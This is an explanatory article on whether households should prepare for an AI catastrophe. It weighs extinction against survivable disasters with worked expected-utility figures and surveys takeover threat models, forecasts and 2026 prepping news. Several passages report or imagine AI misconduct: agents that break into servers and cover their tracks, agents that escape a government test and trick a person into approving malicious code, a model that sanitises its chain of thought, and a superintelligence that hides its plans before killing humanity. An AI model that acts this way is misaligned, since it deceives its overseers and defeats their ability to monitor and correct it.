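# Is it rational to prepare personally for an AI catastrophe?

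## What people are preparing for, and what has to be decided

Personal preparation is what a person or household does to survive a catastrophe, such as storing food and water, building a shelter, buying remote land or learning first aid. People who fear that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a catastrophe have to decide how much of their money and time to spend on preparing. They could spend nothing, fill a cupboard with tinned food, buy a second home far from any city, or spend everything they own, including their retirement savings.

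Some people who build AI share the fear. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and warned that the technology could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on controlling future systems, then put the risk of extinction over the next decade at more than 10%, according to Mint's *How would AI actually kill us all?* A household can't use Hubinger's estimate to decide what to buy, because it covers only the outcome in which everyone dies.

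### Two kinds of disaster

In an extinction scenario, everyone dies no matter how they prepared. A survivable catastrophe kills or endangers many people but leaves survivors, so preparation may affect who lives. An engineered pandemic or a cyberattack that cuts off electricity for weeks could be a catastrophe of this kind.

A person's baseline survival chance, *p*, is their chance of living through a given period without a preparation. The survival gain, *d*, is how much the preparation raises that chance. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a household estimates a 10% chance of extinction over ten years and a 2% chance of a survivable catastrophe. It estimates its chance of living through the survivable catastrophe at 80% without stored supplies and 85% with them. Ignoring other causes of death, the household's chance of survival is 89.6% without the supplies (*p*) and 89.7% with them.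 The gain, *d*, is one in a thousand, and it comes entirely from the survivable catastrophe. The risk of extinction lowers *p* but adds nothing to *d*, because supplies would not help anyone survive extinction.

Whether one chance in a thousand is worth its price depends on what the household gives up for it. Economists and philosophers usually settle such questions by expected utility: they multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. Let *u(W)* stand for how good it is, by the household's own lights, to live with wealth *W*, and count death as zero. Then:

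- without the preparation, expected utility is *p* × *u(W)*;
- with a preparation that costs *c*, it is (*p* + *d*) × *u(W − c)*.

The preparation is worth buying if the second number is larger. The household pays *c* in every future it lives to see, including those without a catastrophe. (Counting death as zero leaves out what people want for their heirs, or for the world after them.) A person's willingness to pay for a survival gain is the most they could give up for it without being worse off in their own judgment. Economists also observe the rate at which people trade money for small reductions in their risk of death. That rate, scaled up to one whole life, is the value of a statistical life.

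### Making the event less likely, or making it less harmful

A household can also spend money to make the catastrophe less likely. Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker gave economists the standard terms for this choice in *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection* (1972). Self-protection lowers the probability of a loss, and self-insurance lowers the size of the loss if it happens. A burglar alarm that scares off thieves is self-protection. A sprinkler system is self-insurance because it doesn't prevent a fire but limits the damage. Ehrlich and Becker compared both with market insurance, in which the buyer pays a premium and collects money after a loss. Market insurance is of little use here because a payout can't help a buyer who has died, and the insurer might not survive the disaster either.

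Stores and shelters are self-insurance against the catastrophe, because they reduce the harm to their owner without changing the catastrophe's probability. Prevention, meaning work or money intended to make the catastrophe less likely, is self-protection. If the loss in question is the owner's own death, a shelter that works counts as self-protection too, because it lowers the probability of that death. Stores and shelters can help only in survivable catastrophes and mainly help their owners, while successful prevention would help everyone, including in extinction scenarios. One household's contribution to prevention may change the odds very little, though.

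### Who prepares, and how good the evidence is

Much of what the public knows about how technology figures are preparing comes from a few remarks that later articles repeat, often without their context.

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, told The New Yorker in 2016 that he had guns, gold, antibiotics, batteries, water, gas masks from the Israeli army and potassium iodide, which protects the thyroid from radioactive iodine. He also had land at Big Sur, on the Californian coast, that he could fly to. SFist (2016) reprinted the passage with its surrounding text, which shows Altman worrying about several things at once. He began with a lethal synthetic virus, then named an attack by AI and a nuclear war over scarce resources as the other popular scenarios. His fallback in a pandemic was to fly to the investor Peter Thiel's house in New Zealand. Dupré's *Numerous Billionaires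 Preparing for End of Society* later presented the same stockpile as a resource against "AI-inflicted armageddon", which is narrower than what Altman said. The list is well documented, but it is ten years old and rests on his own word.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and formerly its chief scientist, told colleagues at a 2023 meeting, "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI," according to people who attended and spoke to the journalist Karen Hao. AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a system about as capable as a human being across the board. Hao reported the remark in her book *Empire of AI*, The Atlantic published excerpts, and Hetzner and Ivanova (2025) covered those in *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker*. Sutskever added that using the bunker would be optional. By this account, he thought governments everywhere would want the technology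 badly enough to put its makers in danger. Such a bunker would protect scientists from other people in a world where governments still function. The BBC's *Tech billionaires seem to be doom prepping. Should we all be worried?* adds that it is unclear whom he meant by "we". Neither article mentions OpenAI building a bunker, and neither Sutskever nor the company answered Fortune's request for comment.

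Less famous people in the field have talked to reporters too, usually anonymously. Rob Price's 2025 Business Insider article about AI workers who prepare opens with "Henry", a source who asked for a pseudonym, according to Holistic News' *Are They Warning Us, or Selling Fear?* That commentary also raises the question of what readers should make of an expert who predicts the apocalypse and has a $39,000 shelter to sell. The seller may well be sincere, but someone who sells shelters is not a reliable source on how many people need one.

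The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2026 on preparation among Anthropic's staff, and two other outlets repeated the finding with slightly different details. The Korea Daily's *AI developers resigning* (2026) reports that some employees are "scouting remote properties" for private refuges. ynet's *אפילו המפתחים מפחדים* ("Even the developers are afraid") reports that early employees looked into buying isolated land in the United States as an escape plan in case the technology got out of control. Both articles describe people looking at land. The Korea Daily's headline says tech workers are buying bunkers, but nothing in the article supports that.

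The Korea Daily also recalls a better-documented plan that nobody carried out. Court filings from 2023 in the bankruptcy of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX showed that foundations linked to the company had discussed buying the Pacific island nation of Nauru and building shelters there. The planners had in mind an event that would kill between 50% and 99.99% of humanity. Even at the top of that range, about 800,000 of the world's eight billion people would survive.

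Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has been the subject of more rumour than any of these people. His compound on the Hawaiian island of Kauai includes an underground space, and the builders signed non-disclosure agreements. Zuckerberg told an interviewer that it was not a doomsday bunker and compared it to a basement, as Smith (2024) reports in *Mark Zuckerberg insists the 5,000-square-foot underground structure in his secret Hawaii compound*. Baxter, in *Apocalypse now?*, spoke to Ron Hubbard, a shelter manufacturer who says he designed the structure. Hubbard said that it is about 2,000 square feet, not the 5,000 that the BBC and Smith give, and that it is labelled a storm shelter in the plans. He also dismissed the rumoured price of more than $50 million. Baxter points out that the label may not show what the structure is for, because it is hard to get permission for anything called a bunker.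 No one has shown that Zuckerberg built it with AI in mind.

Other wealthy owners give reasons unrelated to AI, or mention it as one worry among many. Hubbard talked to Baxter about nuclear war, and about clients who don't trust the government to rescue them. Jon and Eva Harris, who install armoured rooms in private houses, told her that their customers mostly fear organised burglary and that some want a status symbol. Exame's *Como os bilionários da tecnologia estão se preparando para o fim* (2026) names war, climate disasters and public anger at concentrated wealth alongside AI.

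Exame also traces the most quoted statistic on the subject to Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn. He estimated that more than half of Silicon Valley's billionaires have some "apocalypse insurance", by which he meant anything from a bunker to a discreet house abroad. The figure is one well-connected man's guess, and some of those houses may be holiday homes. Thiel never built his planned, partly buried property in New Zealand because the local authorities refused permission in 2022.

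### The autumn of 2026

In the autumn of 2026, interest in preparing for disaster spread well beyond the technology industry. Nik Modi, an analyst at RBC Capital Markets, traced the change to late September, when the Pentagon issued a directive on military readiness and social media users misread it as a sign of a coming 90-day blackout. He also pointed to preparedness campaigns in several countries, including Britain. The Straits Times' *‘Doomsday prepping’ spikes in US as tech outages drive shopper paranoia* (2026) reports his account and the failures that followed in November, when Microsoft's email service broke down, a technical fault grounded aircraft across the United States, and Chase and Apple customers had problems.

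CBS News' *Consumers stock their doomsday pantries as tech outages cause jitters* reports that in the four weeks to 1 November, sales of water-disinfecting tablets rose 154% on the year before and sales of disinfecting wipes rose 72%. This was before the November outages, which fits Modi's view that the misread directive started the rush. Buying then sped up. Mondo's *Strah od tehnološkog kolapsa u SAD*, citing the American broadcaster CNBC, put spending at specialist emergency stores between 12 and 17 November at about 400% above the same days of 2025. These percentages are large partly because few people buy water tablets in a normal year. Steven Shemesh, another RBC analyst, told CBS News that the extra sales were too small to matter to a company of Walmart's size.

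It is hard to tell how much of this was about AI. The Straits Times cites a Quinnipiac University poll, released in September, in which 73% of Americans said they were concerned that future AI systems could threaten humanity's existence. But the poll does not show why people bought generators, and there was little evidence that a rogue AI had caused any of the outages. AI may have contributed indirectly. A growing number of observers thought that some outages happened because organisations were rushing out software updates to fix security holes, which AI tools now find at a record rate.

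Some people prepare with several threats in mind. In WAMC's *Being a prepper once came with a stigma* (2026), Teri Brown, who lives in the suburbs of Denver, says she worries about the electrical grid, AI and political unrest. She and her husband began preparing before the November outages and have stocked two 55-gallon tanks of water and extra food, some of which they freeze-dry themselves. Many of the newer preppers may not keep it up. In Diaz's *Preppers aren't afraid of an outage* (2026), Derrick James, who makes videos on emergency preparedness, says that interest comes in cycles and also rose after Hurricane Katrina and during the COVID pandemic.

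Brown's mixture fits how Michael Mills of the University of Kent, who has studied preppers for more than ten years, describes the movement. He told Walker (2026), in *The internet's latest obsession*, that most modern preppers are reacting to uncertainty in general, whereas Cold War survivalists were often worried about nuclear war. Mills also distinguishes prepping from ordinary emergency readiness, because preppers typically get ready for disasters that last weeks or months, sometimes longer. Chris Ellis, a US Army colonel who studies the movement, counts as a prepper anyone who could survive independently for 30 days. By that definition he finds more than 20 million preppers in the United States, about twice as many as in 2017, according to The Week's *Ready for the apocalypse*. The Browns' tanks would last two people 55 days if each used a gallon of water a day, so the couple exceed Ellis's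 30-day threshold, at least for water.

Mills's distinction matters to the budget because ordinary readiness needs no argument about AI. A few days of food and water are useful in a snowstorm or a power cut, so a household might want them even if it dismissed the idea of an AI catastrophe. Only spending beyond that has to be justified by the fear of AI.

### The argument for spending everything

The most extreme position in the range is the spend-everything argument, that anyone who wants to live should spend all their resources on any chance of survival, however small. The reasoning is that money is worthless to the dead, so a person who keeps some back and dies for lack of a shelter has gained nothing by saving it.

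Critics object that preparing gives no chance of survival in an extinction scenario, so the money would achieve nothing. They also argue that people accept small risks of death every day for money or convenience, which suggests they value a tiny chance of survival at far less than everything they own. A household that spends everything would have no money left if the catastrophe never came. The argument for spending everything would also apply to every other remote danger, and nobody can spend the same money twice. The money might save more life if spent on the household's own health and safety or on preventing a catastrophe. Douglas Rushkoff, a media theorist who has advised wealthy preppers, told Baxter that the whole approach is mistaken because nobody survives for long unless the neighbours do too.

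## Which AI catastrophes leave preparation anything to do

Supplies can save their owner only in a disaster that the owner would otherwise die in and could live through with the right goods. In *When is it worth personally preparing for AI disasters*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where people discuss how to do the most good with their time and money, the author sorts the possible futures into three groups:

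- Life goes on more or less as normal, so nobody needs the supplies.
- Everyone dies, including the people with supplies.
- Things go badly wrong, but preparation still helps some people.

The author calls the last group the "messy middle" and gives five examples: a pandemic far worse than COVID-19 that someone starts with AI's help, AI-enabled cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, a rogue AI that does great damage on the internet before people contain it, large riots over the pace of change, and severe conflict between countries over AI. The author considers pandemics and cyberattacks the best candidates for preparation and recommends precautions that are cheap and useful in many situations.

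Only the middle group of catastrophes contributes to the survival gain, *d*, because in the other two groups the household lives or dies regardless of what it bought.

The messy middle also excludes some catastrophes that people would survive. If an AI took over the world and chose to keep some people alive, their survival would not depend on having stored food. The post's author adds that people can do only a limited amount to prepare for a deep and unprecedented change in the world.

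People who worry about AI have long disagreed about how many catastrophes fall in the middle, where preparation could help. *Prepping*, an index page on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, lists a guide to preparing for "AGI doomsday" and a discussion of whether it is time to talk about such preparation yet.

### The case that preparation is futile

The futility argument is about a misaligned superintelligence, an AI that is much better than the best humans at every mental task and pursues goals that conflict with what its makers intended. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the claim in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, repeated it in a September 2026 CNN report that Scripps News carried. He meant it literally, "like the last human drawing the last breath", and he considers it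 the most likely outcome.

The argument is that an AI that plans better than any human would hide its plan until people could no longer stop it. A household that waits for a warning, such as a long power cut, would therefore get that warning too late, because the AI would already have an overwhelming advantage by the time it interrupted the household's food or electricity.

Someone in a remote house with a well, a year of food and some guns would then face an opponent that controls most of the world's technology, including technology it has invented itself. Soares told CNN that he worries about an AI that could start from almost nothing and build its own nuclear weapons, or something more advanced. He doesn't worry much about one seizing existing weapons.

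One reason such a system might kill even a few families in the woods is that surviving humans might build another AI with different goals, which would be a serious rival. It would also be easier to kill a particular person than to predict whether that person could ever help build a rival. An essayist who writes as A. Nobody goes further, arguing that a system intent on surviving would not tolerate even a tiny risk from a handful of people. In Soares's version, the families would die as a side effect. If an AI can achieve its goals better by running more computers, and has no reason to keep the planet habitable, it could make the world uninhabitable for people.

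A. Nobody also points out that a private shelter depends on the outside world for spare parts, power systems and people who know how to repair the air filters. Its owner expects to wait out the disaster and then return to the surface, but after an AI takeover there might be nothing to return to.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, has an ending of this kind. A misaligned AI makes itself extremely useful during 2028 and 2029, and by the end of 2029 most diseases have cures, poverty has ended, and most people believe that the problem of controlling AI has been solved. In mid-2030 the AI attacks with biological weapons, and most people die within hours. Drones then kill the few survivors, including "preppers in bunkers" and sailors on submarines, so the bunkers in this scenario extend their owners' lives by hours or days.

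Kokotajlo and his colleagues wrote this ending because it seemed most plausible to them, but they do not insist on its details, and they also wrote an ending in which humans remain in control. The scenario illustrates the futility argument but adds no evidence for it.

Anyone who accepts the premises should expect preparation not to improve their chances of surviving a hostile superintelligence. The Forum post favours some preparation but agrees that even the most luxurious bunker would not help. The futility argument can allow that well-prepared people might survive an AI that merely takes over most of the electricity supply and ignores the people it cuts off. Its defenders reply that an AI able to hold the power stations against every army would probably go on to kill everyone, so this scenario is too unlikely to spend money on. They would spend the money on prevention instead.

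### Whether a takeover would kill everyone

Ryan Greenblatt accepts that misaligned AIs might take over but doubts that everyone would die. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, written for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, he guesses that if such AIs had seized effectively all power, about half of the people alive would die, averaging across the possible outcomes. He puts the chance of human extinction in that case at about 25%. He warns that the notes are "low-effort" and the subject very speculative.

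Greenblatt's main point is that an AI with total power would have to give up very little to keep people alive. With no reason to spare them, it would probably kill them as a by-product of industrial expansion. But he thinks sparing them would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach, so a very slight preference for keeping humans alive could be enough. He thinks such a preference is about 85% likely to exist, either because the AI picked it up in training or because some other powerful party would reward the AI for sparing people. He then allows a 20% chance that a slight preference isn't enough, for example because the AI is impatient or is racing other AIs. That leaves about a 70% chance that people are spared the effects of industrial expansion.

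A commenter on the notes accepted the structure of this argument but put the chance that an AI would care about humans even a little at no more than 10–15%. The commenter argued that if developers could make an AI keep caring about humans after it became superintelligent, they would probably have prevented the takeover too. The disagreement is about how much care for humans would remain in an AI whose training had otherwise failed, and nobody has observed such an AI.

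In many of the futures in Greenblatt's estimate where people survive, they survive because the AI lets them. It might destroy the natural environment and keep humans in a shelter of its own, in which case a private stock of food would make no difference. Preparation could help more with another part of his estimate, the deaths during the takeover itself. He guesses that if industrial expansion does not cause extinction, the struggle for power, including failed attempts, would kill about 25% of people on average. He expects more deaths if the AIs are weaker, because a weaker AI would find it harder to win without killing many people. So preparation is most likely to help against an AI that is dangerous but far from all-powerful.

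John Clark Levin read Greenblatt's notes and disagreed about how likely intermediate death tolls are. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, he calls his own expectation "sharply bimodal", meaning that either relatively few people die or everyone does. He thinks humans would fight back, so he considers it unlikely that they would be killed merely as a side effect of factories spreading around them. If he is right, preparation would make little difference, even for someone who rejects the claim that a takeover means extinction.

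### How hard it would be to kill every human

RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, published a study of AI and extinction in 2025. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. He and two colleagues started from the hypothesis that no one can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it. They asked whether an AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, disease or climate change, not whether it would try.

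They concluded that nuclear war would probably leave survivors even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. People are too scattered for the explosions to reach them all, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are not enough weapons to contaminate all farmland. Ordinary global warming would also leave some places habitable. The team did find two possible routes to extinction: a combination of engineered diseases, and industrial gases that warm the planet far more than carbon dioxide does.

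Either would be very hard to carry out. The AI would have to adopt human extinction as a goal, gain control of the necessary physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding its purpose, and keep operating after human society had collapsed. Vermeer's team judged that the attempt would fail if any of these were missing. They also thought someone could plausibly build an AI with all four abilities, perhaps by accident.

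Humanity could survive a catastrophe that killed almost every household. Vermeer notes that a few thousand people could eventually repopulate the world, so humanity could recover even from a disease that killed 99.99% of people. A person with average luck would have a one in 10,000 chance of surviving that disease. RAND did find an obstacle to extinction in the disease scenario that offers preppers some support. An AI would have to reach communities that had isolated themselves, and a community can only do that if it has food, water and somewhere to go. Preppers buy these things, although RAND's argument is about communities, not single families.

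The Existential Risk Observatory disputes RAND's study in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. Its main objection is that people who take over a country seldom do it by killing everyone there. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombing killed 1,150 people in Rotterdam, about one death for every 8,000 people in the country. An AI that gained control of the world this way could kill the rest later, by any method and over any length of time. The Observatory adds that nobody has explained why a superintelligence would limit itself to the three methods RAND examined.

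This objection weakens both RAND's conclusion and the case for shelters. Suppose a family survives a takeover in a remote cabin, and the AI kills the remaining humans three years later. The family's supplies gave them three more years, which may matter a good deal to them, but didn't improve their chance of being alive ten years after the takeover. The objection doesn't establish how likely the later killing is. That depends on the AI's goals, and Greenblatt and his critic could not settle what those would be.

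Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, also disputes the argument that preparation is futile. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he objects that the scenario gives one AI almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are, even though medicine in the same scenario cures cancer by 2029. He estimates that better indoor air could cut the spread of an airborne disease to a quarter, that telling people immediately that they are infected could cut it to a third of that, and that stronger immune defences could divide it by another 1.5. Together these would reduce transmission about eighteenfold, which Buterin thinks would be enough to stop every existing airborne disease, including measles. An attack would then probably fail at least in part, which might deter an AI from trying.

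Buterin admits that the argument is speculative and that a biological war with an AI would still be extremely dangerous. The argument also assumes, perhaps wrongly, that the AI does not already control local security forces, cannot disable all defences at once by hacking, and has not persuaded people that defending themselves is unnecessary. If those assumptions hold, some attacks that would otherwise have killed everyone become ones in which a household's own mask or air filter might help. But most of the defences he has in mind are collective, such as city-wide sensors and ventilation, which a household cannot install itself.

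### Disasters that need no superintelligence

The best case for preparation doesn't depend on the argument about superintelligence. *Preparing for the apocalypse might help prevent it* says there is a decent chance that unaligned AI brings about an apocalypse within about 20 years, but uses "apocalypse" broadly. In its view, war, civil unrest and the breakdown of supply chains or basic infrastructure seem more likely than an AI that tries to kill everyone. Even an AI that tried to disempower people could do it by controlling or destroying their institutions, without killing most of them.

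Some of this could happen between the first AI that matches human researchers and the first superintelligence. That interval might last one to three years, because superintelligence could require enormous amounts of computing hardware, and building the factories would take time even with very fast automated research. It could last longer if governments held the technology back. There would be no superintelligence yet to solve every problem as it came up, and keeping the shops full might not be anyone's priority. Governments and companies could make bad decisions under the strain, so people could go hungry without any AI having planned it. The length of the interval is a guess, and if it turned out to be a few weeks, this part of the case for preparation would mostly disappear.

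Other disasters need only a capable AI and a person willing to misuse it. An attack that shuts down a power grid can also stop water pumps, refrigerators and card payments, so people may run short of necessities even if nobody attacked them directly. An AI could also start a nuclear war by deceiving someone with authority over the weapons. The Existential Risk Observatory points out that the full RAND report treats this as a serious risk, and by RAND's reasoning such a war would leave survivors.

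How much a household can do to prepare for a pandemic depends on the kind of disease. In work on civil defence, RAND distinguishes a disease that spreads quickly between people, one that spreads widely before anyone has symptoms, and one that gets into the environment and threatens animals and plants as well as people. Somebody might survive any of the three, but the same supplies would be useful mainly against the first. A household might hear about a fast-spreading disease in time to stay at home and live on its stores. It would have no such warning of a disease that spread before symptoms appeared, so it wouldn't know to put on the masks it had stored. If a disease had settled into the soil and crops, a few weeks of food would only delay the problem.

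### What the events of 2026 add

The clearest new evidence concerns computer attacks. In *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?*, Sam Schechner of the Wall Street Journal reports that a swarm of AI agents inside OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, gained control of servers and tried to cover their tracks. Separately, agents from Anthropic escaped from a British government test and tried to trick a real person into approving malicious code. Rogue AI agents can therefore already do damage before people contain them, although these incidents were much less serious than a national blackout.

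The agents also tried to hide what they had done, and people found out anyway. That is some evidence against the secrecy that the futility argument requires. An AI that can do serious harm but can't conceal it is the kind that could cause a survivable catastrophe. There is also some evidence in the other direction. Developers monitor a model partly by reading its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces while it works. Schechner reports that in September OpenAI described its new Astra model as better at sanitising that record, which raised fears that later models could reason in ways people can't follow.

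AI's computer skills may not carry over to the most dangerous physical systems. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told CNN that nuclear facilities have no connection to the public internet and follow much stricter engineering standards than ordinary software. The Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, had to arrive on a USB drive. Banks, hospitals and food distributors are easier to reach because they rely on connected systems daily. Prolonged disruption is therefore a more realistic result of today's AI than an AI-launched nuclear war.

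The evidence on biology is thinner. Thomas Larsen, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, cited an Anthropic report about scientists using Claude to research viruses and toxins. He argued that a smarter system of the same kind could trick someone into making and releasing something lethal. Eric Xing of Carnegie Mellon University, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, replied that designing a pathogen is a small part of the work. Producing it takes many steps in the right order and under the right conditions, and he thinks the attempt would most likely fail. He also noted that instructions for chemical weapons have long been public, but laws and controls on materials have kept the weapons rare, as Scripps News reports.

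Xing's objection counts against both kinds of biological disaster, but more heavily against extinction. A pandemic can be far worse than COVID-19 without reaching every isolated community, but it would have to reach them all to cause extinction. Larsen would reply that a future system won't have the limits of present ones, which may be true but can't be tested yet.

The people who expect the worst don't claim that existing models could take over. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which found that current systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher whose estimate of the risk of extinction drew much attention, described the risk from existing models as "low", according to MyJoyOnline. He is worried about models that can improve themselves. For a household deciding what to buy this year,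 survivable disasters are therefore the nearer danger. That may soon change, because Anthropic and OpenAI both say they are close to building self-improving systems.

### Forecasts of catastrophe and forecasts of extinction

Published estimates of the danger are hard to use because they measure different events. Scribner notes that people who give a figure for "doom" may mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, put his figure at 10–20% in August 2026 and called all such numbers wild guesses. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has given 10–25% for a catastrophic outcome, which might not involve any deaths.

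Hubinger, whose personal estimate is more than 10% within a decade, is unusually clear about the event he means. In the post that Fortune (2026) quotes, he wrote that AI "could kill all humans". He added that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence (making it pursue the goals people intend) and isn't clearly on track to get one.

The newest survey of catastrophe covers a shorter period. Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland asked experts how likely various AI dangers were to cause catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030 if development continued on its present path. The lowest figure in the results Scribner charts is 12.8%, for false information, which suggests that the experts counted harms other than mass death.

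An older forecasting tournament is still useful because its organisers asked the same people about both extinction and catastrophe, which they defined as the death of at least 10% of the population within five years. The results, published in 2023, compare experts with superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting world events. *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* gives the median answers.

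| Forecast | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts in the chart by Scribner | Catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities | 2025–2030 | 21.5% |
| The same experts | Catastrophic harm from AI cyberattacks and weapons | 2025–2030 | 21% |
| Hubinger, in Fortune | AI kills all humans | Ten years from September 2026 | Above 10% |
| Tournament experts | AI kills at least 10% of people | By 2100 | 12% |
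| Tournament experts | AI causes extinction | By 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters | AI kills at least 10% of people | By 2100 | 2% |
| Superforecasters | AI causes extinction | By 2100 | 0.4% |

The two tournament groups disagreed widely about the total danger, with the experts' figure for catastrophe six times the superforecasters'. They agreed much more closely about its composition. If extinction accounts for 3 of the experts' 12 percentage points, three-quarters of the catastrophes they had in mind leave survivors. For the superforecasters the share is four-fifths. (Subtracting one median from another is only a rough method, and the 10% threshold leaves out smaller disasters in which supplies might save lives.)

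The tournament's participants made these forecasts before the systems of 2026 existed, and Hubinger's figure for a single decade is more than three times what the tournament's experts gave for the rest of the century. The tournament's ratio doesn't justify adding a 30% chance of survivable disaster to Hubinger's 10% chance of extinction, because people who have raised their estimates of extinction since 2023 may have done so because they expect a sudden takeover. That would make survivable disasters a smaller share of the risk.

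Some recent warnings leave room for survivors. Paul Christiano, a veteran AI safety researcher who had long expected a gradual and safe transition, said in September 2026 that he now saw a meaningful risk of irreversibly losing control of AI in the very near term. "Most people could die," he warned, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). He did not explain what would determine who survived.

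### Why the survivable share matters more than the total

Two hypothetical households are considering the same supplies. Both believe, as in the earlier example, that the supplies would raise their chance of living through a survivable catastrophe from 80% to 85%. They differ only in what they expect in the next ten years. All the figures are invented.

The first household is very frightened and puts the total risk of an AI catastrophe at 30%, made up of 29% for extinction and 1% for a survivable catastrophe. Supplies help only in a survivable catastrophe, so they raise the household's overall chance of survival by 1% × 5%, or one chance in 2,000, from 70.8% to 70.85%.

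The second household puts the total risk at only 5%, with 1% for extinction and 4% for a survivable catastrophe. Preparing raises its chance of survival by 4% × 5%, or one in 500, from 98.2% to 98.4%. The same supplies therefore improve its chance of survival by four times as much as the first household's, even though its estimate of the total risk is only one-sixth as high.

The total risk still matters, because the survivable risk is the total multiplied by the survivable share. If two households agreed on the share, the one with the higher estimate of the total would expect to gain more from preparing. But among people who take AI risk seriously, estimates of the share vary far more than estimates of the total. Soares would put the share close to zero, while the tournament's forecasters implied that it was three-quarters or more.

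If news raises the first household's estimate of extinction from 29% to 40% but leaves its estimate of survivable disaster at 1%, the household has no additional reason to buy food. If it comes to believe that AI will be more sudden and more capable than it had thought, it may even lower that 1%, which would make supplies less valuable to it than before. By contrast, a report that AI agents had kept a regional power grid down for a week might leave the household's fear of extinction unchanged but double the survival gain from storing food and water.

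## How much survival a preparation buys

A household can estimate the survival gain from a preparation by multiplying four numbers:

- the chance that the disaster happens in the period in question;
- the chance that it would kill a particular person who had not prepared;
- the chance that this person can reach the preparation in time and use it;
- the share of deaths that the preparation then averts.

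Suppose a household estimates a 2% chance of a disaster in the next ten years, a 5% chance that it would kill a person who had not prepared, an 80% chance that the person could then reach their supplies, and a 50% chance that the supplies would save them. In 10,000 versions of that decade, the disaster happens in 200, and in 10 of those it would kill the person if they had not prepared. They can reach the supplies in 8 of the 10, and the supplies save them in 4. Preparing therefore raises their chance of survival by 4 in 10,000, or 0.04 percentage points.

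The same formula works for the household whose supplies raised its chance of surviving a disaster from 80% to 85%. Its chance of dying fell from 20% to 15%, so the supplies averted a quarter of the deaths, even allowing for times when nobody could reach the supplies. Multiplying the 2% chance of a disaster by the 20% chance of dying in one without supplies, and then by the 25% reduction in deaths, gives one in a thousand, as before.

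Because the numbers multiply, a tenfold change in any one of them changes the answer tenfold.

| Assumption | Calculation | Survival gain |
|---|---|---|
| The original example | 2% × 5% × 80% × 50% | 4 in 10,000 |
| The disaster is ten times less likely | 0.2% × 5% × 80% × 50% | 0.4 in 10,000 |
| The disaster is ten times deadlier | 2% × 50% × 80% × 50% | 40 in 10,000 |
| The supplies are ten times harder to reach | 2% × 5% × 8% × 50% | 0.4 in 10,000 |
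| The preparation is always at hand and always works | 2% × 5% × 100% × 100% | 10 in 10,000 |

In this example, the disaster would kill an unprepared person in 10 of the 10,000 decades, so preparation can save them in at most 10. If cheap supplies would already save them in 4, even a perfect bunker could save them in only 6 more. A very expensive preparation can therefore have a large effect only for someone who thinks the disaster is much more likely, or much deadlier, than this household does.

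The household also has to estimate how well a preparation would work during the disaster. The household might reach a cabin in the hills 95% of the time on an ordinary weekend, but a disaster that kills half the population would probably also block roads and empty petrol stations. Someone who uses the weekend figure will overestimate the gain. If a preparation would help in several kinds of disaster, the household can add up the gains from each, then subtract any risk of death the preparation creates.

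Nobody has data on deaths in an AI catastrophe. The closest evidence comes from long power failures, because a cyberattack on the grid is one of the more plausible catastrophes that people could survive.

### What people die of in long power failures

In February 2021 a winter storm overwhelmed the Texas power grid and left millions of people without electricity in freezing weather. The state's final count was 246 deaths, and Insurance Journal (2022) lists the causes. The right-hand column below suggests what a household might have had ready.

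| Cause | Deaths | What might have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme cold | 161 | Warm bedding, a safe heater or a warm place to go |
| Existing illness, including missed dialysis or oxygen treatment | 25 | Spare batteries or oxygen for some, but nothing at home for dialysis |
| Dangerous roads | 22 | Enough supplies to stay indoors |
| Carbon monoxide | 19 | An alarm, and a generator kept outdoors |
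| Fire | 10 | Smoke alarms, and battery lamps in place of candles |
| Falls and similar injuries | 9 | Torches |

Of the people who died of cold, 125 were 60 or older. The list has no entry for hunger or thirst. Stored food might have saved some of the people who died on the roads, but a good sleeping bag would probably have saved more lives than a month's supply of rice. Emergency equipment can also kill people. Svitek (2022) notes that portable generators, which people often buy to prepare for a blackout, can cause carbon monoxide poisoning and are among the deadliest consumer products.

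The official count is probably too low. Texas DSHS (2021), the state health department, attributed a death to the storm only when a medical certifier confirmed the connection. Svitek cites a BuzzFeed estimate that the true toll was four or five times the official figure at the time, 151, which would be 600 to 750 deaths. Among Texas's roughly 29 million people, the average chance of dying was about one in 120,000 by the official count and one in 40,000 by the highest estimate. The 5% in the worked example corresponds to a disaster at least 2,000 times deadlier.

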